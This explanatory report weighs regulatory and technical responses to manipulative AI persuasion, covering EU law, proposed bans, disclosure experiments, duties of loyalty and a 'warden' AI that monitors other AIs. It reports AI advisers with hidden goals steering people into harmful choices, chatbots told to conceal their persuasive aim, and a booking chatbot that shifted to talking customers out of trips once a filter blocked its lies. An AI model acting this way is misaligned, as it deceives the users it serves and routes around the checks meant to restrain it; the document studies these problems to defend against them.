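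In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, the largest penalty for manipulative design, to settle the FTC's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. The case, which didn't involve chatbots, suggests that regulators can deal with such designs once they can point to specific screens. If a chatbot words its plea differently for every customer, no single screen would be enough evidence, and a regulator would need many conversations and a way to compare them.

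### What no rule reaches

The table shows how European law applies to the cases discussed so far, assuming that none of them causes significant harm. Article 5 might apply to any that did.

| Case | Law in force | What the 2026 proposals would add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A shop's chatbot lies about stock | Consumer law bans it | A specific ban on false scarcity |
| A companion makes an adult feel guilty for leaving | Consumer law may apply | Certainty that staying online counts as a decision |
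| A companion does the same to a child | Consumer law may apply | A duty to avoid features likely to create dependence |
| An insurer aims a true but frightening story at an anxious customer | Data protection law may apply | A ban if the advert relies on profiling with health data |
| A campaign's chatbot gives only one side | The campaign must identify itself | Nothing |
| A general chatbot leans one way because of its training | The developer must assess the risk if the model is powerful enough | Nothing |

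The gap is therefore small for commerce, and the Digital Fairness Act would make it smaller. It is much larger for influence on what adults believe about politics, science or each other. Consumer law applies only when there is a trader and a commercial decision, the advertising rules only when someone designed a message to influence politics, and data protection law only when personal data is misused. A chatbot can slightly shift the opinions of millions of people through accurate but selective answers without meeting any of these conditions.

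There are good reasons not to regulate some of this. A law against one-sided political argument would apply to most politicians, and a government that could penalise a company for its chatbot's slant could also penalise it when the chatbot criticises ministers. But the same freedom also protects a slant that nobody chose and users can't see.

The AI Act's duties for people who use an AI system also don't apply to purely personal, non-professional activity, although the European Commission doesn't extend this exception to crime. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write messages that will make his partner doubt her own memory. The chatbot's developer still has to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable misuse, but the Act puts no duty on the man unless what he does is a crime.

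## Proposed standards for AI influence and the objections to them

Boine would close the gap by rewriting the ban. She defines manipulation as "using someone as a means against themselves". A company uses people in this way when it exploits them for a goal that doesn't include their own good. For example, it might work out when women feel most insecure and show them adverts for beauty products at those moments. A public campaign that picks the same moments to encourage women to like their bodies isn't using them, because their wellbeing is its goal. She admits that the distinction can be unclear, since any marketer can claim to care about customers, and suggests checking whether the company profits from the decision.

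"Against themselves" can mean against a person's interests, as when an AI system talks someone into buying upgrades he doesn't need. It can also mean using a fact about someone, such as her nervous temperament, to influence her without her knowledge.

### What Boine's ban would catch and miss

Boine's proposed legal text leaves out the word "manipulation", because scholars can't agree on what it means. It would ban an AI system that meets three conditions:

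- It uses techniques or information "beyond a person's knowledge".
- This is likely to cause the person to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
- The decision is in the interest of one of the system's operators, including any goals the system has acquired while pursuing theirs.

The proposed text has no harm condition, so it would cover a sales chatbot that costs each customer €10. Boine also thinks judges would find it easier to apply. They can establish what a person knew more easily than what she consciously perceived, and EU consumer law already includes a test of whether a practice changed a decision.

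But the text leaves out half of Boine's own definition, because it doesn't require the decision to go against the person's interests. Suppose a streaming service infers that you like Danish thrillers and recommends one, which you love. You didn't know what the service had inferred, you wouldn't have found the film yourself, and the service keeps a subscriber. That meets all three conditions, as would much ordinary personalised advertising. Boine could require the decision to harm the person's interests, but this would bring back a version of the harm condition she wants to remove.

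The text also does not cover manipulation for a person's own good. If a health ministry's chatbot exaggerates a statistic to get a smoker to quit, the smoker benefits and the ministry makes no profit. Boine accepts this result because her concern is manipulation that goes against the victim's interests. But she drops the harm condition partly because she thinks manipulation violates human dignity whatever else it does, and the ministry's chatbot seems to violate the smoker's dignity too. A court could say that the ministry has an interest in lower medical bills, but almost every operator would have an "interest" under so broad a reading.

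Even if the text isn't changed, courts could adopt her wider readings of it, in which "subliminal" covers whatever the company knows and the person doesn't, and "purposeful" covers whatever follows from the company's own design choices. For the first reading, she cites the European Commission's 2021 guidance on consumer law, which gives as an example of manipulation a trader who notices that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and targets him with emotional adverts, though he can plainly see them. For the second, she cites the French data protection authority, which advises developers to include a model's riskiest foreseeable abilities when they state its purpose. But a company facing a fine of 7% of its turnover could fairly complain that it had no warning from the ordinary meaning of "subliminal".

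Vagueness is a problem for the rival drafts as well. The Regulatory Review's *Protecting Consumers from the Dark* reports that the legal scholar Mark Leiser thought an earlier version of Article 5 so open-ended that it might not ban anything in particular. He would replace "subliminal techniques" with techniques that influence people "at a subconscious level", and forbid AI systems to influence users' decisions by any means that isn't obvious. But he notes that medicine, psychology and law have no common definition of subconscious influence, so much of the vagueness remains. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) is more precise. It defines deception as an AI system intentionally creating a false or misleading impression, with the aim of distorting someone's understanding or behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. But this definition restores intention and significant harm, the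 two conditions Boine most objects to.

Lawmakers can avoid vagueness by listing forbidden practices, as the proposed Digital Fairness Act does, but a system that learns by trial and error can move to a tactic that isn't on the list. The booking chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues similarly began to talk customers out of their trips after a filter stopped it from lying about bookings.

### Stricter standards for AI than for people

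Tarsney argues that AI should meet a higher standard of honesty than people do. We let a car manufacturer advertise a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won a better one. He thinks this does little damage because people expect it and allow for it, and because no human is so much cleverer than others that selective truths give them great power. AI weakens both protections because it can produce far more misleading content than people can, and may learn to mislead them very effectively without saying anything false. People may also trust AI without checking. For example, Tarsney follows his navigation app so blindly that it could easily send him past a particular restaurant.

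The experiments give his argument about skill only modest support so far. AI's lead over elite debaters was about 5 points on a 100-point scale, and it disappeared when researchers made the AI write short messages slowly. His argument about quantity is stronger, but it also applies to television networks. A rule that depends on who wrote the words would treat two identical leaflets differently if one shopkeeper used AI to write his and the other didn't.

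Tarsney proposes two safeguards. One is what he calls a defensive system, an AI that checks other AIs' statements and adds missing context, such as a note about the competitor's award. Developers could train it by rewarding notes that bring readers closer to the views people reach after long investigation. Those investigations would be expensive, but developers would need to run them only once for each generation of AI.

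The other safeguard is "extreme transparency". AI-generated content would have to disclose the exact model that wrote it, the prompt the model was given and the full, unedited output. A reader could scan a code to see them. Hidden watermarks can't carry that much information in a short message, so Tarsney expects enforcement to depend on AI companies keeping records and cutting off customers who break the rules. He accepts that enforcement becomes much harder once capable models are widely available, as the small Llama model in *Levers* already is.

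He also argues that defensive systems have a natural advantage, because it should be easier to lead people towards the beliefs they would hold on reflection than away from them. Costello and colleagues found, however, that GPT-4o was about equally good at promoting and debunking conspiracy theories. But a correction afterwards more than undid the effect of promoting them, so a defensive system may work well if it can reply.

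### Disclosing what the speaker is and what it wants

Since August 2026, the AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Disclosure respects people's wish to know, but it doesn't seem to make them harder to persuade. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy. The researchers told some that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on how much people's attitudes changed or how accurate they thought the message was.

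Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested AI labels and a stronger kind of disclosure in conversation. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and to hide that aim. Some participants saw a prominent AI label. Others saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

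| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
| --- | --- |
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The study had no group that discussed a neutral subject, so part of each shift may be drift. But people were randomly assigned to groups, so drift can't explain the differences between them. The AI label gave people little new information, because 98–99% of people in every group already thought they had talked to a chatbot. Seeing the instructions cut the effect by half. It also led people to argue back more and to think worse of the campaign, though it didn't make them noticeably angrier.

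A simpler warning had less effect in another experiment. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, had AI talk people out of conspiracy theories, and told some of them beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. The warning weakened the usual 10.9-point effect by an estimated 1.8 points, with an interval from 6.1 points weaker to 2.5 points stronger. It therefore probably didn't halve the effect, though the data don't quite rule that out. The two experiments had different subjects and different disclosures. People may react less to learning that a chatbot is trying to persuade them than to learning that someone told it to hide this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed everything together, so they can't say which part mattered.

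Their result supports Tarsney's proposal to publish prompts, but a chatbot whose persuasiveness comes from its training could have an innocuous prompt, as the airline's booking chatbot might. A dishonest campaign could publish false prompts, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures that auditors can check. People may also stop noticing a warning they see every day.

Halving persuasion isn't obviously an improvement. If the chatbot's arguments were good, people who discounted them may have ended up less well informed. A better test would have the chatbot argue for right answers in some conversations and wrong answers in others, as in the quiz experiment, and measure whether disclosure helps people tell which answers are right.

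### Loyalty to the user

Doctors, lawyers and trustees have a legal duty to put their clients' interests ahead of their own. The American legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed a similar duty for online companies that hold people's personal data, and calls these companies "information fiduciaries". Applied to chatbots, such a duty of loyalty would forbid an AI financial adviser from recommending a fund because the fund pays the adviser's owner a commission, even if everything the adviser said about the fund was true.

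This would cover some cases that other rules handle badly. The insurer's chatbot couldn't use a customer's anxiety to sell her cover she didn't need, and a companion couldn't plead with a user to stay online for the company's benefit. Regulators wouldn't have to show that the influence was hidden or the harm significant. The experiment by Sabour and colleagues suggests that conflicts of interest matter a great deal. An AI adviser with a secret aim led people to harmful financial choices about twice as often as a helpful one did. But the experiment only compares the two kinds of adviser, and doesn't show that a legal duty would make the harmful kind helpful.

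The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen object to a duty of loyalty to users because company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders. Directors can't easily serve both groups if the company earns its money by keeping users online. One could reply that this is a reason to forbid the business model, but then the duty would be far more radical than it sounds.

A duty of loyalty to the user also leaves unclear which of the user's interests a chatbot should serve. Someone who wants to talk to a companion chatbot until three in the morning may wish the next day that it had told her to go to bed. The duty also doesn't protect other people. A perfectly loyal assistant might help a man write messages that make his partner doubt her memory. And the duty doesn't fit campaigning, since a voter who knows that a chatbot works for a candidate has no reason to expect it to serve her interests.

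### Requiring accuracy

An accuracy requirement has some of the best experimental support of any proposal. In one experiment, researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, and it lost more than half of its power to promote conspiracy theories but almost none of its power to debunk them. On ordinary policy questions, where both sides can make accurate arguments, the same rule would probably leave most of AI's persuasive power intact. That would be acceptable if the aim is to stop deception rather than persuasion.

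A standard that only requires AI to be truthful would still let it mislead people with true statements. Tarsney gives the example of a news channel that constantly reports crimes by members of one group, so that viewers overestimate how often the group commits them. Owain Evans and colleagues, in a 2021 paper Tarsney discusses, suggest that truthful AI could help with this too, because users could ask it whether a day of their own research would change their view much. Tarsney likes the idea but doesn't think it is enough, because people can't question an advert, many wouldn't think to ask, and a capable system might gain so much trust that they saw no need to.

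Someone must also decide what is accurate, which is easy for train times but difficult for the effects of a minimum wage. A regulator could avoid ruling on each claim by requiring companies to test their models against professional fact-checkers and publish the error rates. The expert study found large differences in accuracy between models, which suggests that some companies could make theirs much more accurate.

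### A second AI that warns the user

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested something close to Tarsney's defensive system. Their "warden" is a second AI that reads a conversation as it happens and privately warns the user if it detects manipulation. It can't block or change what the other AI says.

The researchers gave 120 people four decisions each. They chose between job candidates, investment funds and business strategies, and decided how much of their computer a coding assistant could access. In two of the four tasks, the AI adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high fee. People made the choice that served this goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was between 38 and 45 percentage points in three of the tasks and 19 points in hiring, where it wasn't statistically significant. The warden was an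 older and weaker model than the manipulator, which is encouraging for efforts to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors.

The warden also led people working with an honest AI to make the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often, partly because it misclassified a fair discussion of two job candidates as steering.

That drawback would matter more outside the experiment, where honest conversations are presumably much more common. If 1 conversation in 100 were manipulative, then in 10,000 conversations the warden would prevent 100 × 0.35 = 35 bad decisions and spoil 9,900 × 0.086 ≈ 851 good ones. If both mistakes are equally bad, the warden does more good than harm only when more than about one conversation in five is manipulative (0.35*p* = 0.086(1 − *p*) gives *p* ≈ 0.2).

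The two mistakes often aren't equally harmful. People who refused the honest coding assistant full access usually offered it the particular files it needed, a sensible compromise. Losing one's savings is much worse than hiring the second-best candidate. If 1 conversation in 100 is manipulative, a manipulated decision would have to be about 24 times as harmful as a spoiled one to justify the warden. This may well be true of large investments and access to private files, but a warden would be a nuisance if it commented on every chat about everyday matters such as dinner.

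### Free speech and paternalism

Labels and warnings add speech instead of forbidding it, so they raise fewer free-speech problems than a ban. But Tarsney acknowledges that compulsory notes would change the usual idea of a free market in ideas, in which speakers decide what to leave out and listeners decide which arguments to avoid. A campaign that must attach a critic's comments to every message isn't speaking entirely freely. He defends the notes because AI may do serious damage before critics catch up. He also thinks that notes on all AI content are less worrying than notes that officials attach to messages they dislike.

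This defence depends on the notes being neutral. Tarsney would want very strong assurances before making them compulsory, for example that the people whose feedback trained the system were a random sample of the population. American courts generally allow governments to require plain, uncontroversial facts in commercial advertising, but are much more suspicious of compelled statements on disputed questions. An AI label would therefore be more likely to survive a legal challenge than a note saying that a candidate's chatbot had left out the best objection to her tax plan.

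Boine's ban would restrict political speech more directly. If a campaign used AI to guess which voters cared about hospitals and sent them a true message about hospitals, it would be using information those voters don't have to win votes it might otherwise have lost. Many people would like to end such targeting, but a voter may prefer to hear about the issue she cares about.

Rules against manipulation can also be paternalistic, because protecting people from bad decisions requires someone to say which decisions are bad. Boine's legal text partly avoids this because its standard is who benefits, and Tarsney avoids it by asking what the person herself would endorse after seeing the evidence. But nobody can give every user weeks to reflect, so a defensive system would have to learn from other people's reflections. Someone with unusual values would then get advice based on what most people conclude.

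People also ask for persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues point to the demand for coaching, weight-loss programmes and help with learning skills. Boine's text works well here if users understand what they have signed up for, as a smoker does when she asks an app to frighten her into quitting. A model trained to avoid every emotional appeal would help her less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attempts to minimise manipulation could make AI less useful.

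### The case for beneficial persuasion

A bad rule might block useful persuasion, and the chief example is the use of AI to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports an experiment in which 2,190 believers described a conspiracy theory and their reasons for accepting it, then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered those reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. Many psychologists had thought that evidence does little to change such beliefs because people hold them to meet psychological needs.

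In June 2026, *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers report that the corrected analysis gives results of about the same size, and *Science* was checking those results when it published the notice. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the findings in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

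*Just the Facts* reports two replications by the original team that also support the result. Average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 in the first experiment (about 14%) and from 80.5 to 65.9 in the second (about 18%), slightly smaller reductions than in the original. The second experiment had a control group that talked about unrelated subjects, and its average belief moved by only 1.4 points. In that experiment, 23% of the people who had leaned towards believing their theory leaned against it afterwards, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

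Costello and colleagues then removed parts of the conversation to see which mattered. When they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Telling it to inform people instead of persuading them made no detectable difference. Neither did roughly halving the length of its replies, which cut the number of claims by a third. A single message written for the individual kept about 79% of the full conversation's effect. The experiments could detect only large differences, so some of these changes may have had small effects, but the AI clearly didn't need charm or a large number of claims to lower belief.

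Rabb, Levontin and colleagues extended the method to some of the oldest conspiracy theories in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that it also works on theories that are still emerging. The benefit doesn't spread far, though. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) estimates, in an exploratory analysis, that talking people out of theories about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk later lowered their belief in other popular conspiracy theories by only about 1.2 points.

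The value of this work is a strong objection to broad bans on AI persuasion, but a weak one to rules about honesty. An accuracy requirement would barely weaken the chatbot, since it persuades mostly with evidence. Being open about its aim would probably not weaken it much either. The original study lacked this openness, because it told participants that they would talk to a neutral AI when the AI had instructions to change their minds. A warden might be more of an obstacle, since it could easily mistake debunking for manipulation.

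Some suspicions of conspiracy are also correct. In the summer of 1972, an American who thought the White House was covering up its part in the Watergate burglary was right, but a chatbot limited to the published evidence might have told her she was probably wrong. A rule requiring accuracy wouldn't have helped her much, but one requiring the chatbot to disclose its instructions would at least have shown her whether the White House had written them.
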